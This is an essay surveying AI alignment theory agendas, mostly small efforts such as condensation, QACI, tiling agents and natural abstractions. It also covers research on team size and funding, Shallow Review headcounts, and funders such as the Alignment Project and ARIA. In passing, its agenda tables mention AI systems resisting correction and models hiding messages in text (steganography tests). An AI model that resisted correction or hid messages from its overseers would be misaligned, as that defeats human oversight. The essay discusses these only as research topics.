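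Sam Eisenstat published condensation, his theory of concepts, as a paper in 2025. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) introduces the theory by comparing it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which covers compressing a message that the receiver will read in full. Eisenstat studies how to organise information so that someone can retrieve the part they need without reading everything. He reaches a conclusion similar to Wentworth and Lorell's, that agents who organise the same data well enough will largely agree on its concepts.

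Garrabrant and Eisenstat also worked with four other researchers on a theory of cause and effect across levels of description, which the Shallow Review lists as *Factored space models*. One of the four, Leon Lang, had co-written the 2023 critique of natural abstractions. Garrabrant has left less of a public record than the others since then, and it is unclear how he supports himself.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left the field after seven years of work on alignment at the institute. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that he concluded nobody alive, himself included, is clever enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which, according to Mother Jones (2026), builds a case for editing the genes of human embryos. He remains as worried about AI as before, and hopes that some of the people born this way will be able to solve alignment.

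The team's ideas survived better than its working arrangements. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant kept producing theory and talking to each other. In a passage that Arb Research reprinted in its 2025 review, Demski recalled that he and his research partners had slowly drifted apart for years. That changed one spring, apparently in 2025, after he and Garrabrant discussed a talk Demski had given many times before. He felt that his usual colleagues had finally arrived at "a shared space". They had lost the institution that paid them to have such conversations, and at least one of them had also lost months of research.

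### QACI and other work that stopped

QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") was the main agenda of Orthogonal, a small organisation that Tamsin Leake co-founded in 2023. Leake wanted to give an AI a goal defined entirely in mathematics, so that the goal's meaning could not shift as the AI became more capable. Nobody can write down human values in that form, so her definition refers to a person whose job is to work them out.

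Suppose a researcher receives a file containing a question, thinks about it for a week, and saves her answer in a second file. Both files contain enough distinctive data to be located within a sufficiently complete mathematical model of the world. The definition substitutes a different question and uses the answer she would have written. In that answer, she can request that another hypothetical version of her receive a new question, with notes from the previous week. A long chain of such weeks could give her centuries to think. Her final answer is a formula for scoring possible futures, and the AI's goal is to get the highest score.

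The AI can estimate the final answer of this process and act on its best guess, much as a mathematician can bet on a digit of π she has not calculated. Nobody has to run the process, and the AI doesn't have to simulate it exactly. Leake expected the guess to improve as the AI grew more capable, so that greater intelligence would help with alignment.

The proposal needs several things that nobody has, including a reliable way to locate a file inside a mathematical model of the universe. It also needs a way to assign probabilities to such models without favouring some that would mislead the AI, a problem Leake discussed in *Epistemic States as a Potential Benign Prior* (2024). Finally, developers would need an AI that can take a formal goal and pursue it. Companies train language models on examples and feedback, and a perfect definition of human values would not by itself make a language model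 pursue those values.

That 2024 post seems to be the last substantial public work on the agenda. Leake does not appear to have published a clear statement that she has stopped, or a reason for stopping, so QACI is better described as publicly inactive than as refuted.

QACI is not among the nine entries in the 2025 Shallow Review's theory section, but its absence is weak evidence. *Methodology* says that for most agendas listed as inactive or without public output, the compilers asked the people involved whether they had missed anything, but it warns against reading much into an omission. The review also contains errors. A commenter who appears to work at AE Studio, a software company with an alignment team, found that all three outputs listed for the company had titles that did not exist.

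An agenda can end at one organisation while the person behind it continues it elsewhere. Arb Research files about half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, under "Graveyard", along with JEPA, a method for learning to predict the world that Yann LeCun championed at FAIR. But LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded a company to pursue the same general approach.

MIRI explained why it stopped an earlier programme, which it had begun in 2017 and kept largely secret. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI repeated this verdict in a strategy update at the start of 2024. Readers who had never seen the work could learn little from its failure, because they could not tell which approaches had run into trouble or check whether the trouble was as serious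 as the two men thought.

### What a successor needs

Demski, who had worked under that policy, wrote that secrecy had left him somewhat burned out. He thought it slowed the research by removing feedback, and he was never sure how a good secret result would have helped anyone. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. Some secrecy may be justified, since work on AI theory could help people build dangerous systems, but an unpublished agenda is unlikely to outlast the people working on it.

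Publication helps most when it includes a precise problem that a stranger can work on, like Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture. Eisenstat's forty-page paper has also attracted outside readers. *Elementary Condensation* tries to work through the mathematics, and *A summary of Condensation* compares the theory with natural latents. Both writers could probably explain the theory to others if Eisenstat stopped working on it, though neither has necessarily become a successor.

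Leake also published a good deal, including a formal version of her definition. A newcomer could study this work, but would have to accept most of her plan before any of it became useful. But someone studying how a network changes during training can estimate λ without any view on alignment, and a company can look for persona features without deciding whether a language model is really a simulator.

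This favours some agendas over others. Singular learning theory and *Simulators* spread quickly in part because they concern models that companies already have, so researchers at universities and companies could use them immediately. Tiling agents and QACI concern systems that nobody has built, and fewer people have taken them up. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but an agenda's spread is a poor measure of whether its premise is right.

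Written work rarely explains everything a successor needs to know, such as which approaches have failed and why the remaining problems matter. People usually learn this by working with someone who already pursues the agenda. In the spring of 2025, Demski ran a part-time project at the AI Safety Camp with four mentees, as he reports in his *Understanding Trust project update*. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of his paper on trust, and the weekly meetings continued after the project ended. Rapoport later helped bring many more people into a neighbouring agenda by mentoring the fourteen people who built the first infra-Bayesian program.

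AFFINE has tried to train groups of people to do this kind of theory. Its first alignment seminar was an intensive retreat where participants taught one another, with an emphasis on finding new ways to frame the problem. A retreat can introduce people to a subject and to each other, but learning another researcher's agenda takes much longer.

A software engineer who used to work at MIRI began doing this with Wentworth in January 2026. He treats understanding Wentworth's work on natural abstractions as a full-time job, and spent the first part of the year mostly studying because he lacked background in some of the subjects he needed. When he described the arrangement, he was still waiting to hear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund would pay for it.

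## What studies of science say about small teams, short grants and diversity of ideas

We can't tell from a handful of alignment agendas whether small teams generally have more unusual ideas than large ones. Researchers who study science have looked for broader patterns in citations, careers and computer models, mostly in established fields such as biology and physics. They have found some support for patient funding and for preserving minority views, but the evidence on team size is much more disputed.

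### Team size and disruption

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. *Nature* published a later version in 2019, and the finding became one of the best known in the study of science.

They scored each work with the disruption index, which looks at later papers that cite the work or anything in its reference list:

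D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work.

The score, D, is 1 if later papers cite the work but never its sources, as if it had replaced them, and −1 if they always cite both. Suppose 12 later papers cite only the work, 4 cite it along with its sources, and 4 cite only the sources. Then D = (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4, which is fairly disruptive.

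Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single-author papers were 72 per cent more likely than five-author papers to be among the most disruptive 5 per cent, but equally likely to be among the most cited 5 per cent. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so differences between scientists explain only part of it.

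The effect is tiny in raw units. For the same scientist, each extra author lowers the index by about 0.00018, so moving from one author to ten lowers it by about 0.0016 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most papers score very close to zero, so a small change can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work, and their own papers tended to gain recognition later. These findings don't depend on the index, and they fit a researcher who takes up a neglected idea and waits years for an audience.

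### Reference lists and an open dispute

The index is sensitive to how many references a paper has. Suppose the example paper also cited a well-known textbook. Five of the 12 papers that cite it but none of its other references also cite the textbook, as do 80 unrelated papers. Now n_i is 7, n_j is 9 and n_k is 84, so D falls from 0.4 to −2/100, or −0.02, although the paper's ideas are the same.

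Larger teams tend to cite more references, so Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for the number of references and citations in their analysis of 7.8 million articles. After this adjustment, disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25.

Earlier work that found higher disruption scores for larger teams had counted only the first five years of citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, found the same pattern with five years of citations, but larger teams scored lower with ten years or more. They argued that a short window is unfair to small teams because small teams' work takes longer to catch on.

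*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanation. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive, whether the researchers counted citations for 2 years or 30.

But random deletion introduces a bias of its own. If a paper extends one landmark result and its reference list is randomly cut from 40 to 10, the landmark has a three-in-four chance of being deleted, though an author limited to ten references would almost certainly have kept it. Later papers that cited both may then count as citing only the new paper. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which sources remain, and describe it as a diagnostic, not an estimate of a causal effect.

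They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also separated recognised breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning papers, from ordinary papers much better than the old one did.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that the new index makes nearly every important paper look disruptive. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a work and only 100 cite one of its references. At most 100 can cite both, so at least 900 cite the work without the reference. The work's score against that reference is then at least (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8, even if the work only extends the reference. Most references have few citations, so a famous paper gets a high average score almost automatically.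 Of 107 Nobel papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive.

That objection seems right, and it weakens the Nobel test, because prize-winning papers are usually far more cited than most of their sources. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5 per cent that built most closely on earlier work. But this doesn't show that single-author papers were more likely to be among the most disruptive.

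There is therefore fairly strong evidence that large teams more often do work that builds closely on existing ideas, but much weaker evidence that small teams produce more breakthroughs. Contrary to the second claim, Huang and Xie found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades.

Even an undisputed result would be weak evidence about independent alignment researchers, because these studies count a paper's authors, and a professor who publishes alone usually has a salary, colleagues and students. The number of authors also differs from the number of people who sustain an agenda. For example, fifteen people worked on the first infra-Bayesian program, although Arb Research counted only three full-time equivalents on the agenda behind it.

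The data also leave out much of what alignment theorists write, because Wu and colleagues studied papers from journals. The pattern they found held in about 90 per cent of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. A paper also needs citations to get a meaningful score, so a strange idea that everyone ignored would not appear in the data as a disruptive failure.

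### Long awards and short grants

Funding may matter more than team size. Wu and colleagues found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Unfunded papers in the same journals and years were considerably more disruptive. This may be because reviewers prefer safe projects, applicants anticipate that preference, or teams feel bound by the plans they submitted. The papers had at most about six years to gather citations, which is a short time for judging small teams, but the same limit applied to the unfunded work.

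The best evidence on how funders' terms affect research comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding established scientists. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private non-profit, instead funded people and let them change direction. Its appointments usually lasted five years, and most scientists got at least one renewal. Reviewers were lenient at the first review and much stricter at the second. A scientist who lost the appointment still received two more years of funding while looking for another funder.

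Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes who worked in similar fields and relied mainly on ordinary grants. The institute's scientists were already more accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled them. They based the weights on each person's chance of appointment, which they estimated from earlier publications, funding, career age and other characteristics. In one version of the method, a prize winner with chance p of appointment gets weight p/(1 − p), so one with a 50 per cent chance counts fully and one with a 10 per cent chance counts for a ninth.

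In the preferred estimates, the institute's programme raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. This suggests that each paper was about 41 per cent more likely to reach the top 1 per cent (1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41). The scientists also changed topics more and used newer terms, which suggests that they explored more.

Azoulay and colleagues also report 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The scientists published 39 per cent more papers overall, so the share that flopped hardly changed. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier work, but the new topics are better evidence of exploration.

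The matching works only if the recorded characteristics capture everything that affected both the appointment and later success. The institute's judges read each candidate's plans closely, and may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the runners-up, who would have made a better comparison group. The appointments also brought generous budgets, prestige and detailed feedback, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a longer award.

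For alignment funders, the study supports giving researchers time to fail, at least once they have a good record. A six-month grant is much shorter than even the project grants in the study, which makes the low odds in the renewal calculation more worrying. Funders who stop early avoid paying for some poor work, but they may also lose some of the best work. They could copy the lenient first review and the continued funding after a refused renewal, perhaps on a scale of months.

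The study is a poor guide to funding newcomers because everyone in it already had a university post, and the institute's scientists typically ran laboratories of 10 to 25 people. Byrnes's position at Astera is closer to these appointments than a first grant to someone without a research record is.

### How a minority view can survive

Another reason to support people outside the mainstream is that a field may abandon a good method after a run of bad luck. This argument comes from a computer model in Zollman (2007), *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, in which scientists sometimes do better as a group when they know less about one another's results.

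Suppose doctors are choosing between an old drug that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They know the old drug's success rate, but think the new one's could be either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 0.5. In each round she treats 1,000 patients, sees her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. If everyone drops the new drug, nobody collects more evidence about it, so the doctors never correct their mistake.

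This can happen easily because the drugs are so similar. The new drug will help fewer than half of a doctor's 1,000 patients about 46 per cent of the time. Suppose it helps 485 and fails 515. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

(0.501/0.499)^(485 − 515) ≈ 0.89

An unlucky batch of results lowers one doctor's belief in the new drug from 0.52 to 0.49, and the doctor goes back to the old drug. If all the doctors share their results, the same batch could also change the mind of anyone who started between 0.50 and about 0.53. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, most never see it. Some keep prescribing the new drug, and the evidence they gather can eventually persuade the rest.

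*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with many other settings. The ring helped noticeably only when there were few scientists, little data in each round and almost no difference between the methods. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. At that success rate, only about 5 per cent of batches would make the better method look worse than the old one.

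The ring was also very slow. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, it always reached the right answer but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected group took 20 and was right 99.12 per cent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to stop a group from settling too early, such as including some scientists who are stubborn or keep trying both methods, or requiring more data before anyone decides. These methods still let everyone learn from all the results.

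Alignment theory has few researchers and little evidence, so it resembles the cases where a group can settle on an answer too early. But the model is no reason to welcome the isolation of independent researchers, who often want more forum feedback than they get. Byrnes is more like the stubborn scientist, since he reads mainstream work and publishes his own but keeps to his premise. He can do this because his salary doesn't depend on persuading the rest of the field.

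Connections between funders may matter more than connections between researchers, because funders who share evaluators could all give up on theory at once. James Evans, who co-wrote the study of team size, recommends in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". The model supports this where funders would otherwise all react to the same bad news, but it doesn't specify how many efforts to support.

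The model also assumes that anyone who tries a method gets data on how well it works. People studying AI systems that don't exist yet may not get that data for years. The model doesn't help funders decide whether such an agenda is worth sustaining.

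## How much of the field's unusual work depends on individuals and very small groups

In a 2022 forum comment, Adam Gleave described alignment as a few agendas pursued at scale, mostly interpretability and training with human feedback, followed by a long tail of very different ones. Most agendas in the tail had a single researcher, usually an independent or a graduate student, or a team of two or three. He thought many of their ideas were valuable and could grow, but large organisations had their own agendas and nobody else was offering support.

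At its strongest, this means that almost all of the field's variety depends on a few people without institutional backing. A funder who dropped them would save very little money and lose most of the unusual ideas. But Gleave was describing an impression, and he had a reason to stress the problem, because he sat on the board of the Fund for Alignment Research, a new organisation that lent engineers and junior researchers to outsiders with their own agendas.

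The estimates in the 2025 Shallow Review make it possible to check him with rough numbers.

### How Arb Research compiled the review

Arb Research covered the year to 30 November 2025. The compilers collected every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post about AI, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and preprints that mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in the title or abstract. A language model made a first pass over more than 3,000 links, which the compilers then sorted by hand, keeping about 800. Ten friends read the draft, and the compilers asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the agendas, paid for the work.

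The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They tried to include early-stage work but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". They probably missed some individuals whose ideas exist only in drafts and private documents. But reading every forum post favours theorists who publish there over academics who do similar work under another name. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

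Some entries also contained errors. Besides its three false titles, the AE Studio entry listed a critique that did not exist. The reader who reported this suspected that a language model was responsible, and Arb Research has since corrected the entry. Two interpretability entries still have identical lists of ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, so at least one is probably a copy.

How the compilers divided the field affects this count more than a few wrong titles do. *Methodology* describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" than the previous year's, meaning that they are grouped more by type of solution than by particular people. A researcher who might once have had her own entry may now share one with seven others, so the number of one-person agendas could fall between editions entirely because of the new categories.

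There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. The 2025 edition came out in December, so the next would not be due until the end of the year. The compilers have also talked about replacing the annual list with one they update continuously.

### Which agendas are small, and who carries them

Excluding profiles of companies and of China, the review lists 74 agendas and gives estimates of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for 63. Eighteen have at most ten FTEs, 41 have more than ten but fewer than 100, and four have at least 100. Post-training has a separate estimate, covering several entries, of more than 500. Gleave's description has no such middle group. Some of the middle is new, such as singular learning theory, which has moved up from the tail since 2022. But part of it comes from dividing interpretability and testing into many entries.

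The review gives no estimate for agent foundations, but the September 2025 headcount lists eight people in its active groups, so it counts as a small agenda too, bringing the total to 19.

The table sorts these 19 agendas by one rule. An agenda rests on individuals or very small groups if most of the people named in its entry work alone or in groups of up to five, and so do most of those who wrote its listed work. It is borderline if only one of these conditions holds, or if the group is slightly too large or too much like an ordinary institute. The entries rarely give employers, so some placements are judgements.

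| Agenda | FTEs | Who does the work | Individuals or very small groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Byrnes | Yes |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Kosoy, Appel and Szücs | Yes |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | Wentworth and Lorell, with three others | Yes |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | Demski | Yes |
| Agent foundations | about 8 | Demski, Eisenstat, the Dovetail group and others; some academics | Borderline |
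| Behaviour alignment theory (formal predictions of what powerful AIs will do) | 1–10 | Wentworth and Lorell; MIRI; academics | Borderline |
| Heuristic explanations (formal explanations of what networks do) | 1–10 | Alignment Research Center | Borderline |
| High-actuation spaces (describing an AI's goals in a way that survives a change of hardware) | 1–10 | Sahil K and seven others | Borderline |
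| Other corrigibility (obstacles to building AIs that accept correction) | 1–10 | Jeremy Gillen; academic cryptographers | Borderline |
| Aligning to context (fitting AI to human roles and practices) | 5 | Meaning Alignment Institute and other small non-profits; academics | Borderline |
| Aligning to the social contract | 5–10 | University researchers | No |
| Aligning what? (treating institutions and cultures as things to align) | 5–10 | Softmax, a start-up; several research groups | No |
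| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works given enough resources) | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Human inductive biases (how people and networks learn alike) | 4 | University groups; Google DeepMind | No |
| Hyperstition studies (how stories about AI affect models trained on them) | 1–10 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others | No |
| Scientist AI (models that predict but have no goals) | 1–10 | Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero | No |
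| Steganography tests (whether models can hide messages in text) | 1–10 | University researchers; Anthropic | No |
| Supervising AIs that improve AIs | 1–10 | Anthropic and others | No |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | Universities and research institutes | No |

Of the 19 small agendas, four clearly rest on individuals or very small groups and six are borderline. The other nine belong to universities, companies, a government body or established research groups.

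Three agendas are borderline cases. Arb Research names only Gillen under other corrigibility, but academic cryptographers wrote three of the papers listed there. The list of names is also incomplete for agent foundations. Nearly all of the eight people named work outside large institutions, but Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who is not among them, wrote or co-wrote four of the ten outputs. The five people named under heuristic explanations would count as a very small group if they did not work for an institute that can hire and replace staff.

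A looser size limit would change little. Six more agendas have size estimates that range from below ten to above it, such as 2 to 20. Only one of them, the study of odd behaviour in language models, could reasonably be said to depend on individuals, because janus and a few others work on it alongside larger groups.

### Three measures with very different answers

The table below shows how much of the field depends on individuals and very small groups, as a share of researchers, of agendas, and of the agendas that reject the assumption that studying today's language models is the best route to alignment.

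| Measure | Clear cases only | With all borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, out of about 600 FTEs | 6–28 (1–5%) | 23–81 (4–14%) |
| Agendas, out of 74 | 4 (5%) | 10 (14%) |
| Agendas that reject the assumption, out of 9 | 4 (44%) | 7 (78%) |

The 600 comes from the September 2025 headcount. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives a similar figure, with about 100 full-time researchers working on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 and six times as many by 2025, though it may rely on the same count. The review's own estimates add up to roughly 1,100 to 2,900 FTEs, even without post-training. This total is higher partly because the same people appear in several entries and partly because the review includes more academics. The four clear cases account for 1 per cent or less of that larger total.

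The share of agendas that depend on individuals and very small groups varies heavily with how the compilers divided the field. They gave interpretability 14 entries and put most of agent foundations into one. If Eisenstat's theory of condensation, Thane Ruthenis's work on world models and Alex Altair's Dovetail group each had an entry, the clear cases would rise from 4 of 74 to 7 of 77, or 9 per cent. Merging some of the interpretability entries would raise the share further. Only in the review's theory section may individuals and very small groups account for most of the agendas. Three of its nine agendas are clear cases, five are borderline, and the government's work on asymptotic guarantees is neither.

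The third measure is closest to what Gleave meant by diversity. It cannot use the full definition of an unorthodox agenda, which requires few researchers, because small groups would then dominate almost by definition. It uses only the assumption test. The nine agendas that reject the assumption are:

- the four clear cases;
- agent foundations, behaviour alignment theory and high-actuation spaces, which are borderline;
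- Scientist AI;
- guaranteed-safe AI, which aims to build systems whose outputs provably meet a formal specification.

The "Other corrigibility" agenda is not among them, because its entry is based on the expectation that companies will build AGI with something like their current methods. The Alignment Research Center's work is not among them either, because it is research on today's networks.

Each borderline case changes the third measure by 11 percentage points but the share of all agendas by only about one. The list of nine is also open to dispute. Research on reinforcement learning safety and on assistance games, in which an AI has to learn what a person wants, often studies agents other than language models. Including both would reduce the share of clear cases to 4 of 11, or 36 per cent. One could also leave out Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI, on the grounds that they differ from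 the mainstream mainly in how they would use a model. The count would then be between 4 and 7 of the remaining 7.

The result is much weaker when counting people instead of agendas. Guaranteed-safe AI has an estimated 10 to 100 FTEs, while the four clear cases have 6 to 28 in total. Institutions could therefore employ most of the people who reject the assumption, even though individuals and very small groups sustain more of the separate agendas.

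### Other assumptions give other answers

Doubting the value of language models is only one way to disagree with the mainstream. Arb Research also sorts agendas by which problems they would help solve, using a list by the researcher known as davidad, and by how difficult their proponents expect alignment to be. Both classifications are the compilers' best guesses.

| Premise | Agendas | Clear cases | With borderline cases |
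|---|---|---|---|
| Studying today's language models is not the best route | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| An AI with goals has reasons to resist correction | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Research should prepare for the worst case | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Aligning one AI with one set of goals is not enough | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these premises depend much less than others on individuals and very small groups. The belief that human values are hard to specify was once distinctive to a few theorists. It now motivates 24 agendas, including work at AI companies on the character of their models. At most four of the 24 depend on individuals or very small groups.

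The last row is the strongest evidence against the general claim. Researchers working on its six agendas reject the common picture of alignment as a relationship between one AI and one user or set of values. They study how multiple AIs interact, whose values count, or whether a market or a culture can be misaligned. Although this is a deep disagreement, university researchers, institutes and a start-up do nearly all of the work.

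In the row on correction, tiling is the only clear case of the six and four others are borderline, so the share could be anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent. Better information about who employs the people in those four entries would narrow the range more than a more careful estimate of FTEs.

### Small does not mean independent

Gleave's long tail included graduate students, most of whom would keep working if small grants disappeared. Byrnes, whose salary comes from Astera, would also keep working.

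Three agendas are both small and independent, which is 4 per cent of the 74 and a third of the nine that reject the language-model assumption. Even these three are not entirely independent. Fernando Rosas, whom Arb Research lists under natural abstractions, is a university researcher, and a government agency helps to pay for Kosoy's work.

Many independent researchers work on large agendas, and the field's range of ideas would be much the same without them. So even an exact count of independent researchers would not show how much of the field's unusual work depends on them.

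### What would stop if these people stopped

All of these counts measure how concentrated the work is in a few people, but not how much of it would disappear if those people left. An agenda can be concentrated without depending on those few people, because others may be ready to take over. Research on emergent misalignment began with one team's surprising result about insecure code, but the review, which covers a single year, lists 17 outputs from many groups. The agenda would have continued even if the original team had stopped after its first paper.

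An agenda can also depend on a single organisation. AE Studio's programme of testing neglected ideas has about 15 FTEs, and the company is its only listed funder, so a change in the company's strategy could end the whole programme. The UK AI Security Institute is the only listed funder of work on asymptotic guarantees. Scientist AI has a much wider set of funders, including ARIA and the Gates Foundation, but it has only two named people and is hard to imagine in its present form without Bengio.

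The four clear cases are dependent to different degrees:

- **Brain-like AGI safety** would probably lose the most. Its entry includes work by several other people, but little of it looks for the circuits behind human social instincts. Neuroscientists who continued with those circuits would not be asking what reward function to give an AI.
- **Tiling agents** would probably shrink to an occasional post or paper. Demski has former mentees who know the subject, but none has yet published a result on it without him.
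- **The learning-theoretic agenda** would leave behind usable theorems, but other learning theorists would have no particular reason to work on the harder step from those theorems to an AI that pursues a person's goals.
- **Natural abstractions** would lose most of the work on natural latents, but the broader question of whether different minds form the same concepts would easily survive.

The review names only ten people under these four agendas, which is less than 2 per cent of 600. If all ten stopped working on them, four of the nine agendas that reject the language-model assumption would lose most or all of their active work. Gleave's claim is much more accurate as a description of dependence within this part of the field than of alignment research in general.

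Even there, the losses might not be permanent. A newcomer could revive an agenda from its published papers, or somebody could reach the same idea independently, as probably would have happened with janus's account of language models. But no second group appears to be working on the specific problems that Byrnes or Demski has chosen, so a revival could take years.

The agendas share researchers, which makes the dependence worse. Demski is named under tiling and agent foundations, Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and Wentworth and Lorell under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. These four are named in four of the ten clear or borderline agendas. If Wentworth and Lorell failed to renew their grants, the field would lose the main researchers on one agenda and two of the six people named on another.

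## Whether governments, universities and companies sustain unusual agendas too

Governments, universities, companies and fellowship programmes already fund some unusual alignment work. If small grants to individuals disappeared, researchers such as Wentworth and Lorell would have to seek money from these sources instead. Whether these sources could replace the grants depends on whom they admit, how long they pay and what they want in return.

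### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By the time the institute announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

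The Alignment Project committed slightly more money in a single round than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Its smallest awards were £50,000 (about $67,000), more than one and a half times that fund's average grant.

About a fifth came from OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore other ideas. OpenAI wants some of them to do work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". This is close to the field's usual argument for unorthodox agendas, although OpenAI itself relies on the dominant methods. OpenAI joined after the institute had vetted the projects, and says its money did not influence the selection.

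However, OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the AI companies, and the awards the institute chose to describe went to well-established people. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system forget things.

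Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method of training networks that borrows from physics. Ordinary methods make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. Their method should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training away from simple but misaligned ones. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

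This list is more adventurous than one a conventional panel might have chosen. Scientist AI is one of the nine agendas that reject the language-model assumption, and agent-foundations researchers have asked Van Roy's question for years. But a theorist working alone would find the terms difficult. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* invites independent teams, while the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires every applicant to be affiliated with a university, research body, non-profit or company, so an unaffiliated researcher would presumably need a charity to host her.

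The institute also judges proposals partly on whether they are "actionable", with tangible outputs and a route to practical use. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher reports on agreed milestones. On a six-month award of £50,000, the researcher would have to cover about £8,300 of costs before the first payment. A university can easily cover this, but someone living from grant to grant may not be able to.

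Awards are also fairly short. The UK AI Security Institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded itself and 6 to 24 months for the rest. It originally promised another round in summer 2026, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely and mentioned only further academic grants. Researchers whose awards ran out in 2026 therefore had no second round to apply to.

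### ARIA and the learning-theoretic agenda

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed it around guaranteed-safe AI, which he had begun developing before he joined the agency. In the original plan, an AI controlling a system such as a power grid would have to supply a proof that its actions met a formal specification, and a gatekeeper would check the proof before letting the AI act.

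ARIA (2024) accepted applications from individuals, and some succeeded. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory behind the programme. University researchers lead 16 of them, but David Corfield and Matteo Capucci appear as independent researchers. Both work on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that the programme uses to combine models of different systems.

Vanessa Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", is on the same list, under the non-profit Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. ARIA wanted new ways to represent different kinds of uncertainty, and Kosoy's agenda provides one, using hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. This part of her agenda was useful to ARIA regardless of what it thought of her longer-term plan for aligning an AI with a person.

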